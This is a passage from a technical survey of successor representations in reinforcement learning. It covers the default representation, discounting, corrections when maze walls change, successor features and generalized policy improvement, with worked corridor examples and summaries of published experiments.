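Discounting removes most of the weight from long walks. The walker goes directly from A to G with probability ⅙, which contributes γ/6 to A's score. It goes directly from B through C to G with probability ¼, which contributes γ²/4 to B's score. When γ is very small, these direct walks account for nearly all of both scores, and the extra factor of γ makes B's score lower than A's. When γ is close to 1, the order depends on the walker's average travel time, including every trip into a dead end, and the four side branches make A look further from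 the goal than B.

Hashimoto, Sun and Jaakkola (2015), in *From random walks to distances on unweighted graphs*, studied the same kind of score as a measure of distance in networks. With sufficiently heavy discounting, it gives the shortest-path distance. With light discounting, it approaches the average time to reach the target, which can be a poor measure of distance in a large network. For points scattered over a plane, with links between near neighbours, they proved under a technical assumption that the average time divided by the number of points tends to a value that depends on the target but not on the start. This happens because the walk usually lasts so long before reaching the target that its starting point stops mattering. The result suggests why a very high gamma can give little information about direction in a large open space, although these networks are not mazes.

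With a very low gamma, the differences in value between distant squares become smaller than the errors in a learned matrix, which is the same problem the flat agent had in PointMaze. In a long corridor, under a coin-toss policy, each further square from the goal multiplies the value by about 0.27 when gamma is 0.5, 0.63 when gamma is 0.9, and 0.87 when gamma is 0.99. Twenty squares away, the value is about 6% of the goal's value when gamma is 0.99, but only 4 parts in a trillion when gamma is 0.5.

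For a single goal, the shortest route is best whatever the discount factor (gamma), so the agent can choose gamma purely for navigation. A low gamma suits nearby goals, while a higher one helps with distant goals because the signal reaches across the maze. An agent that keeps transition counts can compute matrices for several values of gamma from the same experience.

### The default representation

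Piray and Daw proposed a different matrix, the default representation, which also stays the same when the goal moves. Its values let the agent choose well at every later step, not just the next one. To make this possible, they changed the problem the agent solves. The method builds on Emanuel Todorov's work on decision problems that reduce to linear equations.

In this version of the problem, the trip ends at a goal, every other square normally has a cost, such as a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. The agent also has a default policy π_d, which might choose every available passage with equal probability. It pays a control cost for departing from that policy:

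λ Σₐ π(a|s) log[π(a|s)/π_d(a|s)]

The constant λ scales the penalty relative to the rewards. If the agent always takes a move that has probability p under the default policy, the penalty is λ log(1/p) each time.

The best policy now balances reward against control cost. The resulting Bellman equation is

V(s) = r(s) + λ log Σₐ π_d(a|s) exp[V(sₐ)/λ]

where sₐ is the square to which action a leads. The ordinary equation for the best values has a maximum over actions, so matrix algebra can't solve it in one calculation. The logarithm of an average of exponentials is a smooth substitute for that maximum. If we write z(s) = exp[V(s)/λ], the equation becomes linear:

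z(s) = exp[r(s)/λ] Σₐ π_d(a|s) z(sₐ)

Let N stand for the ordinary squares and G for the possible goals. T_N contains the default policy's transition probabilities among ordinary squares, and P contains its probabilities of stepping from them to goals. The solution is

z_N = Z P exp(r_G/λ)

Z = [diag(exp(−r_N/λ)) − T_N]⁻¹

where r_N and r_G list the rewards on ordinary squares and at the goals, and diag places a list of numbers on the diagonal of a matrix. Z is the default representation. When the goal rewards change, the agent puts the new r_G into the first formula and leaves Z alone. It then chooses action a with a probability proportional to π_d(a|s) z(sₐ).

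In the earlier two-room example, with λ = 1 and no movement costs, the room with exits worth 10 and 0 has a value of 9.3, and the room with two exits worth 6 each has a value of 6. The agent prefers the first room, whereas with a random-walk matrix it would have wrongly preferred the second. With λ = 10 the values are 6.2 and 6, so the preference for the first room is much weaker.

Suppose next that earlier training has made the default policy take the exit worth 10 only 5% of the time. The old-policy successor matrix then gives the room a value of 0.5. The default representation still gives it a value of 7.0 when λ is 1, because the exponential of a reward of 10 is about 22,000, which is enough to outweigh the low probability. If the default probability were exactly 0, the exit would add nothing to the room's value, however large its reward.

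### How much of this is gamma

With one goal and the same negative reward for every step, the default representation is closer to the successor matrix than the formulas suggest. In *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025) write both as sums over all paths between two states. The successor matrix weights each path by its probability, multiplied by gamma once per step. The default representation weights each path by its probability times the exponential of the path's total reward divided by λ. If each step has a reward of −1, that exponential is multiplied by exp(−1/λ) at every step, so exp(−1/λ) acts exactly as a discount factor.

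With λ = 1, the factor is about 0.37, below the 0.717 at which the preference reverses in the side-branch example. An agent using the default representation therefore prefers A, stepping from S to A 64% of the time and to B 36%. With λ = 0.5, it steps to A 83% of the time. If λ is greater than about 3, the agent prefers B. Preferring B is correct in the modified problem, because going straight through a junction with six exits departs further from the default policy than going through squares with only two.

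Piray and Daw tested the method in a 10 by 10 maze with 20 blocked squares, a penalty of 1 per step and λ = 1. They computed the matrix once and reused it to find routes between every pair of squares. All the routes matched the shortest paths. A random-walk matrix with a gamma of 0.37 would have ranked the squares in the same order for each goal, so strong discounting explains this result as much as the new formula does.

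Tse and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion. When all ordinary squares have the same reward, they expect the default representation to perform about as well as the successor representation, and they suggest the successor representation may be preferable because it has fewer numerical problems. The default representation is more useful when the agent must choose between unequal goals or when some squares are costly to cross. In a seven-level decision tree with random costs, Piray and Daw's agent came close to the lowest possible average cost. They cite the same task as one where a random-walk successor matrix fails.

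### Adding a goal, and what the method assumes

Any square can become a new goal, but turning it into the end of the trip changes its row in the matrix that the agent has to invert. Piray and Daw avoid a fresh inversion. Let D₀ be the default representation over all squares before the change, m₀ the new goal's column of D₀, and d the change in the goal's row of the matrix before inversion. The new matrix is

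D = D₀ − m₀(dD₀)/(1 + dm₀)

The row d is zero except for the new goal and the squares next to it, which keeps the calculation small. For a single goal, the agent can calculate even less, because the column m₀ already ranks the other squares in the right order.

An agent can also learn the matrix without a map. Tse and colleagues derived a temporal-difference rule for it, and a version that predicts features of the goals instead of individual states. They tested this version in a four-room maze with four goals whose rewards changed. For each new set of rewards, the agent could directly compute the best policy, still taking the control cost into account.

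However, Z includes the costs of ordinary squares. If one of these costs changes, the agent must update the matrix, while a successor agent would only change an entry in its reward vector. A goal must also end the trip, so to visit several goals in sequence, the agent has to treat each leg as a separate trip or include the intermediate goals among the ordinary squares.

The equations also assume that the agent can choose its next square with certainty. Piray and Daw extend the method to chance outcomes by solving the problem as if the agent controlled them, then finding the actions that come closest to the desired moves. This can fail badly. In one of their examples, both actions in a state are equally likely to lead to a reward of 10 or a loss of 10. The method treats the reward as something the agent can choose, so it sends the agent to that state even though another has a higher expected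 value.

A smaller λ brings the solution closer to the original problem, but it requires the agent to multiply very small probabilities by very large exponentials. With λ = 1, a reward of 20 becomes e^20, or about 485 million. Piray and Daw used λ = 10 in one set of simulations to prevent numerical overflow.

The default policy can become a habit. In a four-room maze, Piray and Daw let it drift towards the agent's own choices over 1,000 trips to one goal. This agent did better than one with a uniform default policy when the goal moved within the same room, but worse when the goal moved to another room, because it tended to enter the old room first. The bias was weaker than that of a successor matrix learned under the old policy. Under their learning rule, if the agent takes the same one of four moves on 1,000 visits to a square, the other three still share about 9% of the default probability.

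### Which goal moves a stored matrix can handle

The table covers an ordinary successor matrix with one positive reward, deterministic moves and no further learning of the matrix. For a random-walk matrix, "near" and "far" refer to how far the agent must travel. For an old-policy matrix, they refer to how far the new goal is from the old route.

| Training | New goal | Gamma | Likely result of greedy actions |
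|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | Near | Around 0.5 | Usually the shortest route |
| Random walk | Near | 0.9 or higher | Reaches the goal, but may avoid a short route with many side branches |
| Random walk | Far | Around 0.5 | Works with an exact matrix, but learning errors hide the signal |
| Random walk | Far | 0.9 or higher | Reaches the goal if the matrix is accurate, sometimes by a longer route |
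| Trips to the old goal | Near | Any | Often works, because much of the old route is still useful |
| Trips to the old goal | Far | Any | Little or no signal towards the new goal until the agent relearns or replays |

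## When the maze itself changes

The successor matrix for a random walk depends on the maze's walls, though not on the old route. If someone blocks a passage, the matrix still predicts visits through it, even if the goal has not moved.

### A wall in the corridor

Suppose a wall goes up between squares 1 and 2 of the corridor. A step right from square 1 or left from square 2 now leaves the agent where it is, and all other moves work as before. Yet all nine entries of the random-walk matrix change, including those in the row for square 3.

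An agent that uses temporal-difference learning changes a row only when it takes a step from that square. Suppose someone puts it on square 2 again and again, each time letting it take one step by coin toss, until row 2 settles. The row then satisfies

M(2,·) = 1₂ + ¼M(2,·) + ¼M(3,·)

where row 3 still holds its old numbers. The solution is (2, 66, 22)/45.

| Starting square | Before the wall | Correct after the wall | After updating only row 2 |
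|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.47, 0.40, 0.13 | 2, 0, 0 | 1.47, 0.40, 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.40, 1.20, 0.40 | 0, 1.50, 0.50 | 0.04, 1.47, 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.13, 0.40, 1.47 | 0, 0.50, 1.50 | 0.13, 0.40, 1.47 |

Even row 2 is still slightly wrong. Because its update relies on row 3, it predicts 0.04 visits to square 1, which the agent can no longer reach. To correct row 3, the agent has to step from square 3, and then row 2 needs updating again. If the two rows settle in turn, the false prediction shrinks to a third of its previous value each time.

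Row 1 is a worse problem, because an agent on the right of the wall can't reach square 1 to correct it. If the goal is on square 3, row 1 still gives square 1 a value of 0.13, although the correct value is 0. An agent that can either enter the corridor at square 1 or take another route worth 0.1 will choose the corridor and walk into the wall.

### The detour task

Russek and colleagues tested this failure in their grid version of Tolman's detour maze. The agent explored for 10,000 steps, then made five trips from the start to a reward of 10. The researchers then put a wall across the short path, placed the agent beside the wall 40 times, and let it take one step each time. Finally, they checked which way the agent would go from the start, based on its values.

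The agent with a stored matrix headed for the barrier. In its 40 steps, it had corrected the row for the square beside the barrier, but not the rows for the squares leading up to it. No choice of learning rates or other settings made the agent pass the test.

The agent that recomputes its matrix before each decision took the shortest detour. It had an advantage because it knew from the start where each move would lead in an open grid and had to learn only which moves the walls allowed. SR-Dyna also passed with 10,000 replayed samples, but not with 10.

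The recomputing agent had failed the policy revaluation task, but the detour task has only one reward. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues proved that, in this case, greedy actions reach the goal from any square from which the stored policy could reach it. The agent's estimated policy always gave every available move a nonzero probability, so that policy could still reach the reward by the detour. This doesn't guarantee the shortest detour, but the agent found it here.

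### What recomputing costs

Inverting I − γT takes about a million operations for a 10 by 10 grid and a trillion for a 100 by 100 grid. An agent that needs only one row can instead add up the series for that row, as Russek and colleagues suggest. Each term takes at most 400 multiplications in the smaller grid, since each of the 100 squares has at most four possible next squares. With γ = 0.95, 90 terms cover 99% of the row's total, so one row takes about 36,000 multiplications.

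The same number of multiplications can give the values of all 100 squares for one goal, if the agent applies the series to the reward vector:

V = w + γTw + γ²T²w + …

This is ordinary model-based policy evaluation, and the agent never needs M. Inverting the whole matrix takes about as much work as evaluating 28 goals this way, so inverting saves computation only if the goal moves more than about 28 times between changes to the walls. A planner that works outwards from the goal on a map needs far less computation than either method.

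### Correcting only what changed

A new wall changes only a few rows of T, and the agent can use this to correct M without inverting a large matrix. Let J be the k squares whose moves have changed, and let M_J be the columns of M for those squares. Let Δ be γ times the difference between their old and new rows in T, old minus new. The Woodbury identity, a standard result in matrix algebra, then gives the new matrix:

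M′ = M − M_J (I + ΔM_J)⁻¹ ΔM

This formula requires inverting only a k-by-k matrix. Piray and Daw used it to update the default representation after a wall appeared, and their agent solved the detour task. They note that the formula also works for the successor matrix.

For the wall in the corridor, the formula adds c(s)c(s′)/30 to each entry M(s,s′), where c = (4, −3, −1). The entry M(1,1) rises from 22/15 to 2, and M(1,3) falls from 2/15 to 0. This single update corrects every row, including row 1, on the far side of the wall.

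The work grows with kS² instead of S³. For one blocked passage in a 100 by 100 grid, k is 2 and the correction takes about 200 million multiplications, compared with a trillion for the inversion. If the agent only wants new values for its current goal, it can apply the formula to them directly:

V′ = V − M_J (I + ΔM_J)⁻¹ ΔV

This takes about 20,000 multiplications, and the agent can correct the rest of the matrix later.

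The correction is therefore useful when few squares have changed and the agent already has an accurate matrix. The agent needs the transitions only at the changed squares. But the formula assumes the old M is exact, so any errors left from temporal-difference learning carry over into the new matrix. Tse and colleagues also note that the method works only with tables, which rules it out for most neural networks.

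Pham and Dam (2026), in *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*, report timings for a planner that uses the matrix γM to propagate a changed reward through the environment and decide which values to update first. The planner gets the products it needs by solving equations, so it doesn't store M. The walls stay fixed in their tests, but rows of T change whenever the policy does, which calls for the same algebra as moving a wall. They dropped an early design that stored columns of the matrix because a one-row correction did the same job with work proportional to S.

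They also timed the low-rank correction against an iterative method that solves the new equations from scratch, using changes equivalent to eight altered rows. With 400 states, the correction took 22 milliseconds and the iterative method took 37. The two took about the same time at roughly 650 states, and at 900 the correction took 86 milliseconds and the iterative method took 63. The crossover depends on their code and computer, and it applies to computing one product, not a whole matrix. Still, it suggests that a low-rank correction isn't necessarily the fastest choice in a large maze.

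Correcting the successor matrix also doesn't change the policy it was learned under. Piray and Daw warn that the correction therefore isn't enough for re-planning, because the old policy won't suit the new maze. Their warning seems too strong for a random-walk matrix with one goal, but it matters for an old-policy matrix. For example, an agent in a corridor of ten squares, with the goal on square 10, might have a matrix that assumes it always steps right. A new door then opens from the left end of square 1 straight to the goal. The agent never steps left under the stored policy, so neither T nor M changes, and from square 3 it walks seven squares right instead of taking the three-step route through the door. With a corrected random-walk matrix, it would go left.

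When there are several walls, the agent has to apply the corrections in sequence, working out each one from the matrix that already includes the previous ones. It can't add up corrections worked out separately, because the term for each element depends on which other elements are present. *Compositional Sequence Generation in the Entorhinal–Hippocampal System* names this as a drawback of the Woodbury identity. In the corridor, suppose the agent has separate corrections for a wall between squares 1 and 2 and a wall between squares 2 and 3. If it adds both to the original matrix, M(1,2) comes to 0.1, but it should be 0 because square 1 is sealed off.

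### Learning how the rows are related

When the agent steps from square 1 to square 2, it gets evidence that row 1 should contain γ times row 2. If row 2 later changes, row 1 should change by γ times as much, but temporal-difference learning doesn't store the connection between them.

Geerts, Stachenfeld and Burgess (2019), in *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences*, estimate the successor matrix M with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking unknown quantities from noisy observations. The filter stores an estimate of each entry of M, the uncertainty of that estimate, and its covariances, which describe how its error tends to vary with the errors in other entries. It computes the usual prediction error for a successor matrix, but uses the covariances to spread each correction over the whole matrix instead of changing only the current state's row.

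In one test of the filter, the agent learned two sequences of states, 1→3→5 and 2→4→6, which ended in $10 and $1. The second phase swapped the endings, so that 3 led to 6 and 4 led to 5, and the agent never started from state 1 or 2. After a step from 3 to 6, the filter raised the predicted visits to state 6 from state 1 as well as from state 3. Like people, it adjusted partly to the new transitions, and it did so without any replay. Temporal-difference learning left the predictions from states 1 and 2 unchanged.

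Geerts and colleagues say the filter must store an n² by n² table of covariances for n states, which is 100 million numbers for a 10 by 10 grid. With the settings in their simulation, one n by n table is enough, which is 10,000 numbers for the same grid. All columns of M can share this table because the initial uncertainty and the noise are the same for every column and independent between columns, and the updates preserve this.

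A sudden wall is harder for the filter, which assumes that the matrix drifts slowly. Geerts and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may suit abrupt changes poorly. The old covariances can also shift estimates in the wrong direction. Before the wall went up in the corridor, the predicted visits to square 1 from squares 1 and 2 tended to rise and fall together. When the agent on square 2 meets the wall, the filter correctly lowers M(2,1) but also lowers M(1,1), which should rise from 1.47 to 2 because an agent on square 1 can no longer leave.

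### Carrying predictions to a different environment

The methods so far assume that the agent can list its states. Larger environments need successor features instead. *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (Abdolshah, Le and colleagues, 2021) treats the successor features from old environments as noisy measurements of those in a new one. It combines these measurements with new observations using a Gaussian process, which estimates a function from known values at similar points. The more the environments differ, the more noise the method should assume in the old measurements.

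A proven bound limits how far the resulting action values can fall short of the best ones. Part of the bound shrinks as the agent gathers observations. Another part grows with the difference between the old and new transition probabilities, and no amount of new data removes it.

In all three experiments, the method beat fine-tuned successor features and a linear mapping from old features to new ones after 1,000 observations in the new environment. The maze experiment gives little evidence about new walls, though. The 10 by 10 mazes had obstacles in different places, but the agent could walk through them for a penalty of 50, so a move from any given square had the same result in every maze and only the rewards differed. A better test of changed transitions was a simulated cart balancing a pole, where the pole's length increased from 0.5 to 3 metres.

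The method also takes a lot of computation for a small maze. It combines 500 observations from each old environment with up to 1,000 from the new one, so it has to invert matrices of up to 1,500 rows. Recomputing the successor matrix of a 10 by 10 maze requires inverting a matrix of 100 rows, which takes about 1/3,000 as much computation.

More recent work studies agents that keep learning as their environment changes. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) covers transitions that change continuously, and notes that earlier work mostly used successor features where only the rewards changed. When transitions change, both the features and the predictions have to adapt, which can make learning unstable. *ATLAS* (2026) attaches successor features to a learned graph of the environment and uses a locked-room task to test how quickly an agent learns new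 transitions. Its agent also recovered almost immediately after the goal moved, while two standard learners without such a graph had to relearn the environment.

### Goals that end the episode

Moving a goal can itself change the transitions. In many tasks the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, so moving the goal also moves the place where episodes end. A successor matrix learned with the old goal contains no visits beyond it.

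Suppose the goal is on square 2 of the corridor and ends the episode, and the agent learns its matrix by starting from either end and choosing each move by coin toss. The rows are (1.33, 0.33, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.33, 1.33). If the goal moves to square 3, the values are (0, 0, 1.33), and an agent on square 1 has no reason to step right. The zeros arise because no training walk continued past square 2, not because the agent had a habit of taking one route, since its moves were random. Training an agent to remain at its goal forever has the same effect. The damage is small if the old goal was in a corner, as in the experiments of Lehnert and colleagues, because few routes pass through a corner.

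To avoid the problem, the agent should define M for the maze alone, as if walks continued through every possible goal, and treat the ending as part of the current task. The agent never sees what lies beyond a square where its episodes stop, so it has to explore without stopping at the goal or fill in the goal's row from a map. It also must not record the jump back to the start as a step.

With a single goal, this does not change how the squares are ranked. The column for square 3 is (2, 6, 22)/15 if walks continue after reaching it and (1, 3, 11)/11 if they end there, and the first is a constant multiple of the second.

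If other rewards or penalties are present, the agent should subtract the visits that would have come after the goal g. For every other square s′, the corrected entry is

M(s,s′) − M(s,g) M(g,s′)/M(g,g)

and the entry for the goal itself is M(s,g)/M(g,g). This is the Woodbury correction for one changed row, which Piray and Daw use when they turn a square into a goal. The agent keeps the original matrix and applies a fresh correction whenever the goal moves.

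*Universal Successor Features for Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (2020) marks the end of an episode with a discount factor that can depend on both the goal and the state. The discount factor is zero wherever the current goal ends the episode. An agent that stores its transitions without end markers can then reuse them for any goal, as long as it has seen what happens after each square.

*The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Esterhuysen and Jonsson, 2026) instead fixes in advance which states end an episode. Its table has a row for each ordinary state and a column for each terminal one, and gives the best values for any set of terminal rewards, with the same kind of control cost as the default representation. A maze with 96 ordinary squares and four goal boxes needs 384 entries, compared with 10,000 for a successor matrix. This works well if the boxes are at dead ends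 and end the trip whether or not they hold food. It doesn't suit a goal that could be on any square, because the agent would have to treat every square as terminal and could never plan a route through one.

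## Storing several policies and choosing among them

An agent whose goal has moved several times has learned several routes, and each may cover places that the others miss. It can keep a separate set of predictions for each old policy and, when the goal moves again, use whichever set leads to the new location. Most methods of this kind store successor features, which take much less space than a full matrix.

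### Features in place of squares

Suppose the agent describes each state s by a short list of numbers, its features φ₁(s), φ₂(s) and so on. One feature might be 1 wherever there is food and 0 elsewhere, and another might be 1 in every puddle. Suppose also that the reward is a weighted sum of the features:

r(s) = Σᵢ φᵢ(s) wᵢ

The successor features of an action are the discounted sums of features that the agent expects if it takes that action in s and then follows a given policy:

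ψᵢ(s,a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φᵢ(sₜ)]

Substituting the weighted sum into the definition of an action value, and exchanging the sums as for the successor matrix, gives

Q(s,a) = Σᵢ ψᵢ(s,a) wᵢ

The successor matrix is the special case of successor features ψ in which each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. The agent can learn ψ without the matrix by using the ordinary temporal-difference rule with each feature in place of the reward.

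Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, developed this method for tasks that share an environment and differ only in their rewards. Their main test shows how much space the method can save. The agent moves through four rooms containing 12 objects, any of which it may already have picked up. A successor matrix would need a column for each of the 4,096 combinations of collected objects at every position. But the objects belong to three classes, and all objects in a class carry the same reward, so four features are enough, one for each class and one for the goal.

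### Finding the new weights

When the rewards change, the agent has to find new weights. This is a regression problem: the agent knows the features of the states it has visited and the rewards it received there, and it looks for the weights that minimize the squared error. It can do this one step at a time with the rule

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α [r − Σⱼ φⱼ(s) wⱼ] φᵢ(s)

With one feature per square, this reduces to the simple rule that corrects only the current square's entry. When squares share features, the agent can learn about many places from one reward. Once it has picked up one object and learned its value, it knows the value of every other object in that class. In the four rooms, Barreto and colleagues' agent had a good estimate of the new rewards after only 200 steps.

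The agent can only learn rewards that are weighted sums of its features. Suppose the corridor agent has one feature for square 1 and one for square 3. If the goal moves to square 2, both features are 0 there, so no choice of weights can produce a reward on that square. Barreto and colleagues point out that the linear condition isn't restrictive in itself, because any reward function can serve as one of the features. But the agent has to choose its features before it knows the next reward. Having one feature per square lets the agent represent any set of rewards, but requires storing the full matrix.

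### Rewards that are not a weighted sum

Separate features for colour and shape can't represent a preference for particular combinations. Suppose a maze contains equal numbers of orange boxes, blue boxes, orange triangles and blue triangles. Orange boxes and blue triangles are worth 1, and the other two are worth −1. Orange objects are then worth 0 on average, and so are blue objects, boxes and triangles. The best-fitting weights therefore predict 0 for every object, and the agent has no reason to collect or avoid any of them.

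Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2021), in *Successor Feature Representations*, replace the sums of features with predictions for whole combinations. Let ξ(s,a,φ) be the discounted number of times the agent expects to meet the combination φ, and let R(φ) be its reward. Then

Q(s,a) = Σ_φ ξ(s,a,φ) R(φ)

Orange boxes now have a separate entry, so R can be any function of the features. This is in effect a successor matrix with columns for combinations of features instead of states.

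They compared their method with ordinary successor features and Q-learning in a four-room maze with such objects, over 300 tasks of 20,000 steps each. When a linear model could predict the rewards with an average error of 0.125, their method and ordinary successor features performed about equally well. When the error was 1.625, ordinary successor features earned less than half as much reward as their method. In a driving task where the reward depended on the distances to three markers, ordinary successor features did worse than Q-learning.

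The method scales poorly when it must make predictions for combinations of distances. In the driving task, Reinke and Alameda-Pineda divided the distance to each marker into 11 ranges and made separate predictions for each marker, which works only if the reward is a sum of separate terms for the markers. Otherwise, the agent would need predictions for 11³ = 1,331 combinations, and each further marker would multiply that number by 11. The agents' advantage also largely disappeared when they had to learn the features from data.

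### Generalized policy improvement

Suppose the agent has stored the successor features of n policies, usually ones it learned for earlier goals. When the goal moves, it finds the new weights w. In each state it then computes the value of every action under every stored policy, Qⁱ(s,a) = ψⁱ(s,a)·w, and takes the action with the highest score of all:

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ Qⁱ(s,a)

Barreto and colleagues call this generalized policy improvement. With 250 stored policies, four actions and four features, a decision takes 4,000 multiplications, and the work grows in proportion to the number of policies. The agent repeats the comparison in every state, so it can use one policy's predictions in one room and another's in the next.

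With one feature per square, two stored policies, "always left" and "always right", are enough to reach a goal at either end of the corridor. The table shows the scores when the goal is on square 1.

| Square | Action | Score under always left | Score under always right | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | right | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | left | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | right | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
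| 3 | left | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | right | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The agent goes left from every square, and the higher scores equal the action values of the best policy. With only the predictions for the policy of always going right, both actions on square 3 scored 0, and the agent could get stuck there. If the goal moves to square 3, the mirror image of the same calculation sends the agent right.

The pair also handles a goal on square 2, which neither policy was meant for. The agent steps onto square 2 from either end. Both actions lead away from it, so the agent steps off and comes straight back, collecting a reward at every other moment. Starting from square 2, this earns 1.33, the most any policy can earn. Always left or always right alone would pass through square 2 once and earn 1.

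Each score assumes that the agent takes one step and then follows a single stored policy forever, so the agent can miss a route that requires two policies in succession. Suppose one policy moves the agent east along a hallway and another moves it north wherever possible. The new goal is several squares up a passage that leads north from the middle of the hallway. From the western end, the first policy takes the agent past the passage and the second keeps it against the wall, so every action scores 0. A step east followed by the northward policy reaches the goal only from the square just before the passage.

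### What the two theorems guarantee

Barreto and colleagues prove that the new policy π is at least as good as every stored policy, in every state, apart from a penalty for errors:

Q^π(s,a) ≥ maxᵢ Qⁱ(s,a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

Here the Qⁱ are the exact values of the stored policies under the new reward, and ε is the largest error in the agent's estimates of them. With a single stored policy, this is the ordinary policy improvement theorem.

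When the value estimates have no errors, the proof extends the argument for a single policy. At each step, the agent switches to another stored policy only if that policy's expected score from there on is at least as high, so the agent's expected score never falls below the one it started with.

This theorem compares π only with the stored policies, which might all be useless for the new goal. A second theorem compares it with the best possible policy. Let w be the new weights, let wⱼ be the weights of the old tasks, and suppose the agent has stored the best policy for each old task. Then

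Q\*(s,a) − Q^π(s,a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)

where Q\* is the value under the best policy and φ_max is the greatest length of any feature vector. The loss is small if the agent has already solved a task with similar weights.

This bound gives no information when a goal moves between squares. With one feature per square, the weights for any two goals worth 1 are √2 apart, whether the squares are neighbours or in opposite corners. In the corridor, where gamma is 0.5, the bound on the loss is about 5.7, but no action is worth more than 2. Changing gamma doesn't help, because the bound is always 2√2 times the largest possible value. The bound is more useful for small changes in several rewards. If one of them changes by 0.1, the corridor agent loses at most 0.4. Barreto and colleagues ask how to choose features so that tasks with similar weights also have similar policies.

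If the true reward isn't a weighted sum of the features, there is a further loss. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda quote a later version of the bound that adds a term for the distance between the true reward and the nearest reward the features can express.

### Two hundred and fifty tasks in four rooms

In Barreto and colleagues' navigation experiment, the agent started in one room and had to reach a goal in the farthest one, picking up good objects and avoiding bad ones on the way. The goal's location and its reward of 1 stayed fixed. Every 20,000 steps, the three classes of objects received new rewards, drawn at random between −1 and 1, so the best route changed. Each set of rewards defined one task. Each agent faced 250 tasks, and the results are averages over 30 runs.

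The baselines were Q-learning, which started each task with fresh values, and probabilistic policy reuse, which stores earlier Q-learning policies and sometimes follows one while learning a new one. The successor-feature agent stored a new set of successor features for every task and had to learn the weights from the rewards it received. All three agents were told when a new task began, and all chose 15% of their actions at random.

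Policy reuse collected about twice as much reward per task as Q-learning, and the successor-feature agent collected more than twice as much as policy reuse. This comparison is fairer than those in which a Q-learner keeps its outdated values, because Barreto and colleagues tried Q-learning with and without resets and kept the version with resets, which did significantly better. They also tried several settings for each agent and reported the best. However, they gave the successor-feature agent one important advantage, features that predicted the rewards perfectly. Versions that had to learn their features from the first 20 tasks also beat both baselines by a wide margin, although their inputs contained everything needed to reconstruct the perfect features.

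Switching off generalized policy improvement, so that the agent used only its newest successor features, showed where the gain came from. This reduced agent still did better than policy reuse at first, but later the two earned reward at the same rate. The complete agent stayed ahead throughout. Separating predictions from rewards therefore helped the agent early on, but most of its lasting advantage came from choosing among stored policies.

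A second experiment is closer to the problem of a moving goal. A simulated two-jointed arm trained on four of 12 targets, and its performance on the other eight also improved, although it had no policies for them. The features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the agent had also learned how close its policies would bring the arm to the eight untrained ones. The weights for any two targets are again √2 apart, so the improvement suggests that the method can work well even where the second theorem guarantees nothing.

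### Choosing a matrix by the similarity of rewards

Madarasz tested generalized policy improvement on goals that moved more often. In the walled maze, which had 8 by 8 squares, the start and goal changed every 20 trials, and the agents received each new reward function. Each agent ran for 4,500 trials, and each trial ended when the agent reached the goal or after 75 steps.

Of the four agents, one kept updating a single successor matrix. Another used generalized policy improvement with four matrices, and once all four were in use, it overwrote one at random for each new task. A third had one matrix for each quarter of the maze and used the one for the quarter that contained the goal.

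Madarasz's own agent also had four matrices, but it worked out for itself which goals should share one. For each state on its path, it computes a smoothed reward from the rewards it received up to three steps before and after:

v(sₜ) = Σₖ γ^|k| rₜ₊ₖ, with k from −3 to 3

It then divides by the sum of the discount factors. Goals that are close together along the agent's paths produce similar patterns of smoothed reward. The agent stores one such pattern with each matrix and estimates each pattern's probability given the rewards it has been collecting. At every step it samples a matrix from these probabilities and takes the greedy action for the current reward. It also updates each matrix in proportion to its probability, so policies for neighbouring goals end up in the same matrix.

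| Agent | Matrices | Total steps | Average steps per trial | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix chosen by similarity of rewards | 4 | 34,100 | 7.6 | 0% |
| One matrix per quarter of the maze | 4 | 38,500 | 8.6 | 5% |
| Single matrix | 1 | 39,800 | 8.8 | 10% |
| Generalized policy improvement | 4 | 40,000 | 8.9 | 5% |

The totals are for each agent's best setting, and the random actions are those that remained after an early period of exploration. The similarity method took about 15% fewer steps than generalized policy improvement, a saving of a little over one step per trial. Random actions explain part of this difference. The single-matrix agent made almost one random move per trial, each of which can waste up to two steps. But the other agents did worse when they explored less, so they couldn't simply have dropped these moves.

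Generalized policy improvement with four matrices did no better than a single matrix, and with ten it did worse than with four. Madarasz concludes that the agent was failing to generalize, not running out of storage. Which policy scores highest depends on how narrowly each one keeps to its route. A policy that always turns off just before the new goal can score lower than one that wanders widely and occasionally reaches the goal by chance.

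This is consistent with the first theorem, which allows for errors in the stored values. Taking the maximum tends to select overestimates, and each extra matrix adds more values that might be too high. The matrices in Madarasz's maze probably contained large errors, because each task lasted only about 180 real steps, compared with 20,000 in the four rooms. This is likely even though the agents also replayed five stored transitions per step.

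The ranking changed in Madarasz's other mazes. In the maze with puddles, where the agents had to discover each new goal, generalized policy improvement earned a total of 20,100 with four matrices and 19,000 with six. The similarity method earned 13,300 without exploration bonuses and 27,100 with them. Madarasz didn't try the bonuses with generalized policy improvement. Generalized policy improvement had another advantage in this test because it received a signal whenever the task changed. In a continuous maze with neural networks in place of tables, the similarity method earned 32,400 with bonuses. A single network with a bonus earned 31,000, so most of the benefit there came from better exploration, not from storing several policies.

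Choosing by similarity can also help when a path is blocked. In a simulated Y-maze, two routes led to the same goal, and a barrier sometimes closed one of them. When the expected rewards did not appear along the blocked route, Madarasz's agent switched to a matrix for the other route, while an agent using generalized policy improvement struggled.

### Which policies are worth storing

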